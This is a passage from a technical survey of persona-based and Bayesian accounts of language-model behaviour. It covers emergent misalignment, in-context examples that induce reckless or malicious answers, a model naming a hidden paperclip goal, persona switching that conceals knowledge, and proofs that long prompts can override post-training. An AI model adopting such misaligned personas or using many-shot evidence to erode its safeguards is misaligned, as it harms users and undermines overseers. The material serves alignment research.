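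Post-training does add something new, however. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) points out that the distribution over characters is far from uniform and that the Assistant has a special place in it. Post-trained models can recognise when they are generating the text, while base models, which have only been pretrained, cannot. The paper interprets this ability as recognition of the Assistant, the one character that most post-training shapes.

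The behavioural evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words that implied a secret goal, it named paperclip-making, the stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal, so it presumably came from pretraining text. But any good predictor of human writing would produce "our ancestors", whether or not it kept track of a stable character. A better test would show that inducing one trait also produces others.

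### Traits that arrive together

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the reported rate depends heavily on the questions, with 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

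On the persona account, the flawed code is evidence about who wrote it. Suppose that a program's author is conscientious, careless or malicious, with prior probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, and that they write a flawed program 2%, 30% and 60% of the time. Suppose also that the malicious author gives harmful answers to half of all unrelated questions and the others never do. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

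| Flawed programs seen | Conscientious | Careless | Malicious | Chance of a harmful answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 61.8% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 31.1% | 62.2% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 19.9% | 79.8% | 39.9% |

None of the programs contains harmful advice, yet they raise the chance of it from 0.5% to about 40%, because one latent variable governs both the code and the advice. The same reasoning applies to a model, described by Marks and colleagues, that was trained to use archaic names for birds. It also began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for example that there were 38 American states.

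Now suppose the user had asked for a flawed program, say for a lesson on security. All three authors would comply about equally often, so the likelihood ratios would be close to one and the program would be almost no evidence about its author. Betley and colleagues tested this in a control experiment that kept the same code but presented it as teaching material, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

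In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training technique. They added a short instruction to each training example that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without the instruction. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training instruction asked for Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also found that a single instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the emergent misalignment produced by three data sets. One of these sets contained nothing harmful, only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A control instruction about writing code, similar in form but with no mention of flaws, didn't help.

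Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction "explains away" the apparent malice in the data. They also offer a simpler explanation that needs no inference about character, in which the instruction makes the responses less surprising, so training changes the model less. But the models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, which is hard to explain if the instruction merely weakened training. The persona account can explain it, since the instruction removes the evidence of malice but leaves the evidence about how this character writes code. It less easily explains why mentioning "malice" worked noticeably better than mentioning "evil", since the difference would hardly matter to a reader judging an author's motives.

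Nadaf compared the inference account with one in which breadth is a by-product of optimisation. In this rival account, training pushes the weights in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in activation defined a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of judged answers to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

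He also found that the same amount of bad data did more damage when spread over four subjects than when confined to one. A Bayesian reader would expect this, because bad advice in four fields looks like a trait of the writer, while bad medical advice alone could come from someone who is just ignorant of medicine.

Some of Nadaf's other results fit less well. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked more than a persona. His fine-tuned models also didn't reproduce the contrast with teaching material. They gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measure, the relative probability of misaligned and aligned answers, did show a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training. On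 that measure, ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. These results all come from one researcher and one model of moderate size.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides further support for the idea that the structure exists before narrow fine-tuning. In both base and post-trained models, the activations that test questions produced before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The inference account predicts this if training selects among existing characters, but a by-product of optimisation would also depend on how the network was arranged beforehand.

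### The same spread without training

All of these experiments changed the weights. If post-training and context are both evidence about the same variable, examples in the context should have a similar effect. Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported such an effect in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on more recent models in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

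In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then answered 64 questions, most of them on other topics. About 30% of its replies were misaligned when the examples were presented as an assistant's earlier answers, compared with less than 1% when the same advice was presented as excerpts from documents. The gap remained on 35 questions chosen to have no connection with money or danger, where the rates for the financial examples were 28.6% and 1.1%. An automated judge scored the replies, and two people who rated a sample without knowing which condition each reply came from found nearly the same rates.

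An inferred task of "give reckless financial advice" would not change an answer about philosophy, so the model seems to have inferred a trait. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, because a model that simply followed an implied instruction to continue in the same manner would behave the same way, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations. The experiments do show that exposure to harmful text is not enough by itself. This is unsurprising on a Bayesian account, because a document that quotes bad advice is weak evidence about the character who consults it.

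The models differed a great deal. The table shows misaligned replies with eight examples, as a share of all replies.

| Model | Reckless financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (32 replies) | 40.6% | – |
| Grok 4.1 (128 replies) | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (128 replies) | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 (32 replies each) | 0% | 0% |

The zeros come from few replies. Even if the replies are independent, no cases in 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. But they show that the strong effect in Gemini isn't general to current models. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, gave no misaligned replies to financial examples even with 128 of them in its context.

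Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples for Gemini. The percentages here exclude incoherent replies.

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

For financial advice, the rate peaked at two examples and then fell as refusals became more common. If every example added evidence for a reckless persona, the rate should instead have risen and then levelled off. The inference account could still explain the fall if a long run of reckless advice is better evidence of a test or an attack than of a reckless assistant, but the data don't require this explanation. The whole curve comes from a single set of examples, so the fall may reflect which examples came later in the list.

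Liu and colleagues also compared two of the sources of context that the prize-and-frog game separates: the assistant's own earlier turns and the output of a tool. They placed the reckless advice in one or the other, then asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini gave misaligned replies at similar rates in both cases, between 45% and 52%. Grok gave them 35% of the time after financial advice in its own turns, but 1% of the time when the advice came from a tool. A theory about characters predicts Grok's pattern but not Gemini's, since a character's own words are better evidence about it than a tool's output is.

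Good examples in the context can also counteract the effects of bad training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines models that misbehaved in a particular domain after fine-tuning. Adding between 2 and 32 well-behaved examples from that domain to the context almost eliminated the problem, except for Llama-3-8B on a gender-equality task. This shows that context can outweigh training, but not that the models inferred a better character, since the examples came from the same domain as the test.

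### How much of the conduct belongs to the persona

Marks and colleagues say their theory leaves open whether an AI assistant could still surprise someone who knew all of the Assistant's traits, beliefs, goals and intentions. They describe a range of possible answers.

On the operating-system view, at one end of the range, the network is a neutral engine and only the characters it runs pursue goals. Post-training changes those characters or adds simple mechanisms such as a content filter. The opposite view is that the network itself has goals, possibly very alien ones, and plays the Assistant for its own purposes. The usual image for this view is a shoggoth, a formless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If this view is right, the Assistant's good character guarantees little, because the network could stop playing the Assistant.

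An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with two imagined personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, an investigator who looked for signs of dishonesty in the personas would find none, because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, yet the system as a whole would be concealing what it could have said.

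Other characters may also lie behind the Assistant. One persona might pretend to be another, as a person might play a compliant employee to keep a job. Or the model might continue a story whose plot leads a helpful assistant to a bad outcome it never intended. This second possibility resembles the "Waluigi" argument that describing a virtuous character also makes its opposite easier to produce.

Post-trained models still behave much like base models when the text isn't laid out as a chat, which narrows the range of possibilities a little. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and continued the file. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably pursue them outside the chat format too, and Marks and colleagues see little sign of that.

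The other observation counts against a purely neutral engine. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, and ended the text just before the result. The model gave 88% probability to the result that led to the task it liked and 1% to the other. The pattern generally held across 50 variants, while the base model mostly stayed near 50%. The model was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside the Assistant's turn. The cause could be a preference of the network itself, a tendency to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits carrying over into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

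### Objections

The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) that talk of imitation makes the training task sound too easy, because predicting a text can require abilities that its author lacked. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers in which each product of two primes comes before its factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose primes such as 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that has read only "8633" must factor it to predict what follows, and for large primes factoring is far harder than multiplying.

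Defenders of the simulator view can accept this, because their claim is about what happens when text is sampled from a predictor and doesn't limit how much skill prediction requires. But given the objection, one cannot conclude that the network's abilities are roughly human just because the Assistant resembles a human character. Knowing the character helps predict what an assistant will try to do, but it is much less useful for predicting what the network can do.

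The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a different criticism in "the void" (2025). When Askell and colleagues at Anthropic built an early assistant in 2021, they gave a pretrained model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful AI and had it continue the text. No such AI existed at the time, so the training text could not describe a real one. In nostalgebraist's account, the model had to play a character that nobody had properly written, and the samples left most of that character's personality unspecified.

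In Bayesian terms, an underspecified character is a wide distribution. Many personas fit the evidence about equally well, so a modest amount of context can favour one over another. This might be why an assistant that denies having preferences in a fresh chat can acquire a favourite language later, if post-training fixed the standard answer and little else about the speaker. Newer assistants have more evidence about their character, because their pretraining data includes a great deal of text about earlier chatbots, and Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the character it wants. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which extra pretraining text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave better or worse. Training can therefore specify the character more fully, but whatever other text is available will also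 shape it, including stories about AI that pursues paperclip production at any human cost.

Reinforcement learning raises a harder problem, because it might lead a language model to pursue goals that don't come from any character. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play Go at a superhuman level purely by being rewarded for winning. They were not trained on any text, so a character can't be the reason they play to win. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the post-training of language models.

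There is a mathematical reply, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley set out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π₀ is the original model, r the reward and λ the weight of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

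This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A response that the original model would never give still has probability zero after training, so in theory reinforcement learning only selects among responses the original model could already give.

The reply is much weaker with realistic numbers. Anthropic has used a λ of 0.001, at which a reward advantage of 0.02 multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The prior is still in the formula, but it barely constrains the outcome, and behaviour that no character in the training text would plausibly show can become the norm. Actual training also stops well short of the optimum, so the result depends partly on the path training takes.

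Marks and colleagues accept that a large increase in post-training could produce agency outside any persona. But they expect networks to reuse the characters they already have where possible, because this is the simplest way to fit training data made of conversations. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression from working with these models daily is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behaviour, though nobody has yet measured whether this is so.

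### What characters add to the arithmetic

Bayes' rule doesn't specify which latent variables a model infers. The simulator account proposes that the model infers a speaker with traits that go together, which leads to predictions that a theory in which the model infers a task does not make. Misconduct in one subject should spread to others. It should spread less when the request explains the misconduct, and more when the evidence comes from several subjects. The experimental effects are mostly in the predicted directions, with exceptions in Nadaf's fine-tuned models and in Gemini, which treats its own words and a tool's the same way.

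The account doesn't predict how large any of these effects will be, because nobody has a list of a language model's personas, their prior weights, or the probability that each would write a given sentence. With the invented numbers in the table above, a handful of flawed programs is enough to make the malicious author dominant, but real fine-tuning on 6,000 flawed programs produced misaligned answers 6% or 20% of the time, depending on the questions. Most of the weight may have gone to characters who write bad code but are otherwise decent, or training examples may count for far less than independent evidence would, and the theory is consistent with both explanations.

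It also gave no way to predict that two examples would change Gemini's behaviour while 128 would leave Qwen2.5-72B's unchanged. As with the small models that ignored flipped labels, Qwen's behaviour may have stayed the same because the prior weight was small or because each example gave only weak evidence. If the evidence adds up steadily, a plot of log odds against the number of examples can separate the two explanations, because the prior weight sets where the line starts and the evidence per example sets its slope.

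## How fast accumulated examples change behaviour

If every example adds the same amount of evidence, the log odds change linearly with the number of examples. Researchers have fitted two formulas based on this idea to language models. One keeps the relationship linear, while the other lets later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, so their forecasts differ greatly over a long session.

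### The Bayesian scaling law

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives the probability that an ideal Bayesian predictor would assign to the next example after reading n examples of the same task.

Suppose there are only two tasks. Let α be the prior weight of the task behind the examples, p₁ the probability that this task gives to each example, and p₀ the probability that the rival task gives to it. Arora and colleagues assume that the examples are identical. Reading n of them therefore multiplies the first task's weight by p₁ⁿ and the rival's weight, 1 − α, by p₀ⁿ. Averaging the two tasks' predictions by these weights gives

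$$P(\text{next example} \mid n) = \frac{\alpha\, p_1^{\,Kn+1} + (1-\alpha)\, p_0^{\,Kn+1}}{\alpha\, p_1^{\,Kn} + (1-\alpha)\, p_0^{\,Kn}}$$

The extra parameter K, the efficiency, allows for the fact that real examples differ in length and content. If K is 0.1, ten examples do the work of one. In log odds, the formula is simpler:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{task} \mid n)}{P(\text{rival} \mid n)} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + K n \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

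Setting α = 0.001, p₁ = 0.3, p₀ = 0.1 and K = 1 gives the earlier example of the careful and careless authors.

Lowering α delays the change without altering its steepness or end point. Lowering K stretches the whole curve, and lowering p₁ mainly lowers the final plateau. In principle, the fitted parameters could show whether post-training has made a behaviour less likely at the start, slower to emerge or weaker once it emerges.

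### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small transformers they had trained on GINC, an artificial corpus created by Xie and colleagues. They compared it with three formulas that make no Bayesian assumptions. One was a power law, which Anil and colleagues had used in a 2024 many-shot study to describe how behaviour changes as examples accumulate. The others were a bounded power law, which flattens at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of examples.

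The researchers fitted all four formulas to the complete curves and got almost the same errors, between 0.027 and 0.028. The error is the typical size of a miss divided by the average measured probability. They then fitted only the first part of each curve and predicted the rest. The table averages the errors over five model sizes.

| Share of curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded power law |
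|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law extrapolated clearly better than the power law from 5% of the data, but the power law had caught up by 10%. The Bayesian law's advantage also depended on simplifying it. The full version fitted complete curves well but had an error of 0.182 when extrapolating from 5%. With five tasks, it needs a separate parameter for how each task scores every other task's examples, while the simplified version uses one value per task for all the others' examples.

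The fitted parameters were also plausible. GINC mixes its five sources equally, and the fitted prior weights were noisy but roughly equal. Longer examples gave a higher K, as expected if they carry more evidence.

For the tests on real models, Arora and colleagues used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks covered common-sense facts, logic, three personality traits and compliance with harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. The logistic curve's small advantage over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but most of the other differences weren't.

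These averages combine very different results. For Llama 3.1 405B, every formula had an error below 0.02 on the personality questions and about 0.35 on the harmful requests. The averages also don't measure forecasting accuracy, because the researchers fitted the formulas to each model's whole usable curve.

Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't show that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

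Some curves lack the slow start that distinguishes the Bayesian account. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted a scaling law to the scores of 12 Llama-2 models on arithmetic, common sense and translation, without assuming that a model infers a task. According to the survey *Context Scaling* (2026), the law multiplies two saturating power laws, one in training compute and one in context length, and applies a penalty when the text exceeds the context window. The first few examples brought most of the improvement. The Bayesian law can also produce this shape if a task is already likely before any examples, because the log odds then start near or above zero and the curve begins at or past its steep part.

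### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior weight on complying with harmful requests and on the three unwanted personality traits, but the posterior still rose to its plateau as examples accumulated. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

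The result supports the first half of that claim better than the second, because the other fitted parameters changed as well:

| Behaviour | K before tuning | K after | p₁ before tuning | p₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
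| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges cover answers that express the trait and answers that reject it, which the researchers fitted together.)

For the personality traits, efficiency fell to between a quarter and two-fifths of its earlier value. The evidence per example is K ln(p₁/p₀), and p₁ changed too, so this drop doesn't mean that the tuned model learned more slowly from examples. Before tuning, the model's fitted plateau on these yes-or-no questions was little better than chance. Afterwards, enough examples made it answer consistently almost every time. On harmful requests the plateau fell by more than half, so tuning seems to have weakened the behaviour as well as made it rarer. Even so, a lower prior weight didn't stop examples from changing this model's behaviour.

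In a cleaner test of post-training, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their small GINC models on text from only one of the five sources. Modest amounts of training mostly moved the prior weights towards that source, though larger models needed more training before their priors shifted. With more training, the models also became worse at predicting the other sources, even after many examples. DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one output over another, made predictions worse for all five sources, including the preferred one. So post-training can change more than the prior, depending on the method and the amount.

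### The belief dynamics model

In the Bayesian scaling law, the hundredth example adds as much to the log odds as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dropped this assumption. They studied traits such as narcissism, using yes-or-no questions about whether the speaker would make a given statement. Each example in the context answered one of these questions as a person with the trait would.

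Their derivation starts by counting mismatches. Every example fits the trait, and every example counts one unit against the alternative, which is any behaviour without the trait. The evidence should therefore grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier work had found that a model's loss on the next example falls as a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues suppose that the loss on the nth example, above its eventual minimum, is A n^(−d). Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

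$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\, n^{-d} \;\approx\; \frac{A}{1-d}\, N^{1-d} \;=\; \gamma N^{1-d}$$

They use this sum as the total evidence. With the starting log odds b and a term for steering, the complete model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{trait})}{P(\text{no trait})} = b + s\,m + \gamma N^{1-d}$$

Here γ is the strength of the evidence and d is the discount exponent. When d = 0, the log odds grow linearly with the number of examples, N. When d = 0.5, total evidence grows as the square root of N, so if γ = 1, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds about 0.05.

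### Steering as a change of prior

The term s·m describes activation steering. The researchers build a vector **v** for each trait in the same way as a persona vector, multiply it by a strength m, and add the result to the activations while the model runs. A negative m pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose the log odds of the trait are a linear function of the activations **h**, say **w**·**h** + c. Steering changes this to

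$$\mathbf w \cdot (\mathbf h + m\mathbf v) + c = (\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf h + c) + m\,(\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf v)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the text in the context. In Bayes' rule, the part of the log odds that doesn't depend on the text is the prior, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change of prior. They could test this interpretation because it predicts that a given amount of steering should move the log odds equally far after 2 examples and after 50.

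They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and also checked it on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All three are instruction-tuned models from 2024. The five sets of questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each set, they varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 29 steering strengths, averaging results over 100 random sequences of examples at each combination. They then fitted the formula's four parameters to the resulting 725 averages.

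The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour. Its predictions of the crossover point, where the two behaviours become equally likely, correlated at 0.97 with the measured values. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and both were 0.97 for Gemma. Predicting the crossover point is the harder test, because a high correlation over the whole grid is easier to achieve when many of the measured probabilities stay near 1 over long stretches.

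These predictions were for new steering strengths, but only at numbers of examples that the formula had already been fitted to. They don't show that someone could forecast the effect of 128 examples from the first ten. The researchers also chose data sets on which they expected models to reach nearly full agreement within 128 examples, which left out cases where behaviour changes little.

In further tests, the correlation was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the traits after only a few examples, and 0.96 for a task with three answer labels. It fell to 0.87 for traits that models are likely to express from the start, such as an interest in science. Even the three-label task compared only two ways of labelling, so the Bayesian model has been tested only with two competing concepts. It also describes averages, which can hide abrupt changes in individual conversations.

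Steering has limits. Under strong enough steering, Llama's answers drifted to 50% regardless of how many examples the context contained, and steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) also found that steering works for only some concepts and layers.

Whether steering acts like a prior also depends on how long it lasts. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a sequence of coin flips and steered them only at the last few positions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the predicted chance of heads as much as a real difference in the flips would have, and the change persisted through a neutral passage about a library. After sixteen new flips, however, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% when real flips had caused it. Qwen3.8-27B,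 a newer model with a different architecture, kept the steered change about as well as a natural one. Steering is therefore better described as a change of prior when it continues throughout the text, as in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, than when it is applied briefly.

### Crossover points

The crossover point N* is where the log odds reach zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives

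$$N^* = \left[-\frac{b + s\,m}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-d)}$$

Suppose the log odds start at −6, a probability of about 0.25%, with γ = 1 and no steering. Without a discount, six examples bring the odds to even. With d = 0.5, the square root of the number of examples has to reach 6, so it takes 36 examples.

| Starting log odds | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6 | 11 | 36 | 1,296 |
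| −12 | 12 | 27 | 144 | 20,736 |

Making the starting log odds twice as negative doubles the number of examples needed to reach the crossover if there is no discount, but quadruples it at d = 0.5 and multiplies it by 16 at d = 0.75. Post-training that lowers the prior weight therefore gives much more protection if the discount is strong. Steering also shifts the starting log odds. At d = 0.5, a push of +3 raises them from −6 to −3 and reduces the number of examples needed from 36 to 9.

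The discount also makes the change more gradual. With a starting value of −6, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 4 and 8 examples without a discount, and between about 14 and 67 with d = 0.5. The discounted rise can still look sudden on a logarithmic axis, but someone reading the conversation would see a long period of mixed behaviour.

A result with no visible change is hard to interpret without knowing d. Qwen2.5-72B gave no misaligned replies after 128 examples of reckless financial advice. If γ is 1 and the odds had not yet reached even, the straight-line account implies that its log odds started below −128, a probability of practically zero. With d = 0.5, they need only have started below about −11.

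The difference is even larger in long sessions. The coding session that ended with a preference for Python had 9,643 agent steps. If each had been an example with γ = 1, the total evidence would have been 9,643 without a discount, 98 with d = 0.5 and just under 10 with d = 0.75. Evidence still grows without limit for any d below 1, but the total with d = 0.75 wouldn't overcome a starting value of −12.

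### Is the discount part of the inference?

Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because evidence that grows linearly with the number of examples didn't match what earlier studies had measured. The fix is slightly awkward because the finished model doesn't reproduce the power law from which they derived the discount. If the log odds grow as N^(1−d), the loss on the next example eventually shrinks roughly as exp(−γN^(1−d)), which is faster than any power law.

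Correct inference can still produce diminishing returns when examples contain overlapping information. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) interpret the discount this way when they use the formula in *Belief or Circuitry?*.

Diminishing returns also appear if the alternative to the trait is a mixture of characters. For example, suppose someone with the trait always gives the matching answer. Of the people without it, 90% give that answer one time in ten and 10% give it eight times in ten. The first matching answer adds 1.8 to the log odds of the trait. It also makes the people who rarely give such answers less likely, so the second adds only 0.8, the third 0.3, and later ones about 0.2 each. The reader applies Bayes' rule exactly, but a formula with only two concepts would need to discount later examples to fit the result.

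If different sequences of examples reach the crossover at different points, averaging their curves produces one that is shallower than any of them. A fitted d may partly reflect that spread.

The discount can also be hard to separate from the starting log odds. Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks through networks of words and measured how well it predicted which word could come next. In one of their two conditions, the fitted baseline for the starting log odds stopped at −15, the lowest value allowed. A lower value would have fit better, so the data had not determined where the model started. From experiments on the model's activations, they concluded that it predicts both by inferring a structure and by copying earlier transitions. If so, a fitted discount describes the combined effect of two processes.

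Coin flips remove some of this uncertainty, because separate flips of one coin provide independent evidence and an ideal reader knows exactly how much each flip should change its estimate. Li and colleagues used them to distinguish a prediction from the amount of evidence behind it. One head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but another flip should change the first estimate much more. The researchers gave models a record of flips, added sixteen new ones, and compared how much the old and new flips affected the answer. An ideal reader would weight every flip equally, so a record of 64 flips would count as much as 64 new ones.

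Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a record of 64 coin flips counted for as much as 20 to 53 new ones. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When Li and colleagues measured the probability of the next flip directly, 64 flips counted for only 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, and flips after the first 32 added little. Because the flips were independent, overlapping information can't explain the shortfall, and the models were giving old evidence too little weight.

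Li and colleagues, however, found that new flips counted for more than old ones, which doesn't quite match the discount in the formula. If later examples counted for less because they came later, the old flips would have counted for more. If every example lost the same share of its weight as the total grew, old and new flips would have counted equally. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games whose answers depended on counting letters. When models answered directly, the letters at the end of the sequence had the most influence. After repeated games, the models became more confident but gave less probability to the correct answer. A curve made from examples that all point the same way can't show how much old and new examples each count, because it shows only the total evidence.

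Layout also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the sixteen new flips when they continued on the same line as the old record, but responded to them when they were in a separate section. A written count of the 64 flips carried as much weight as 9 to 151 new flips, depending on the model and the question. No single value of d could explain all these results.

Other recent tests also show large departures from ideal updating, in more than one direction. *BayesBench* (2026) found that the larger of seven open-weight models could react too strongly to evidence about a coin. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that sixteen pieces of evidence moved the log odds of the correct verdict about three times as far in Qwen3 as in Claude Opus 5, when Qwen3 answered without reasoning. The larger shift could reflect better use of the evidence or overreaction.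 *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

There is good evidence that models answering directly don't combine evidence as an ideal reader would, but little evidence that N^(1−d) describes how they actually combine it. For now, the formula is most useful as a summary of average curves under fixed conditions.

Reasoning changes the result substantially. When three of the models that Li and colleagues tested wrote out their reasoning first, they counted the old flips, added the new ones and answered from the total. Records and summaries of 64 flips then carried the weight of 58 to 67 flips. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the record. A model has much less reason to keep a written tally of evidence about its own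 character during a coding session than to count heads when someone asks it about a coin.

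## The theorem that a long enough prompt can bring out a behaviour

Scaling formulas summarise how models behaved as researchers gave them more examples, but they don't establish whether context can bring back every behaviour that post-training has made rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Levine and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions under which it can and works out how much text would be enough, using a framework called Behaviour Expectation Bounds. The revised, peer-reviewed version (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), which has the same title, gives exact lengths where the first version gave only growth rates.

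The paper's main claim is that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. The 2024 abstract adds the qualification "within the limits of this framework", which matters because the proof requires more than a non-zero probability.

### Scores and components

The framework starts with a score for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. Every sentence has a score B between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The proof assumes that correct scores exist but doesn't require anyone to calculate them. A model's expected score after a context s is the average score of the sentence it would write next:

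$$B_P(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s)}\,[B(s')]$$

All the results concern that one sentence. A model that wrote a single bad sentence and then corrected itself would still count as misbehaving.

Wolf and colleagues then split the model's distribution over texts into two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The component P₋ is ill-behaved and P₊ is well-behaved. They can be pictured as two groups of training text sources, sorted by how their authors behave. With no context, the model's expected score is the weighted average of the components' scores. If P₋ has a weight α of one in a thousand and the components score −0.9 and +0.95, the model scores 0.948, so a test without context would hardly detect the bad component.

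Context changes the weights by Bayes' rule, as with the careful and careless authors. The log odds of the bad component start at ln(α/(1 − α)), and a text s adds ln(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) to them. To turn this into a guarantee, Wolf and colleagues need the text to keep supplying evidence. They require that, after a text of any length from the bad component, the next sentence favours that component by more than β on average:

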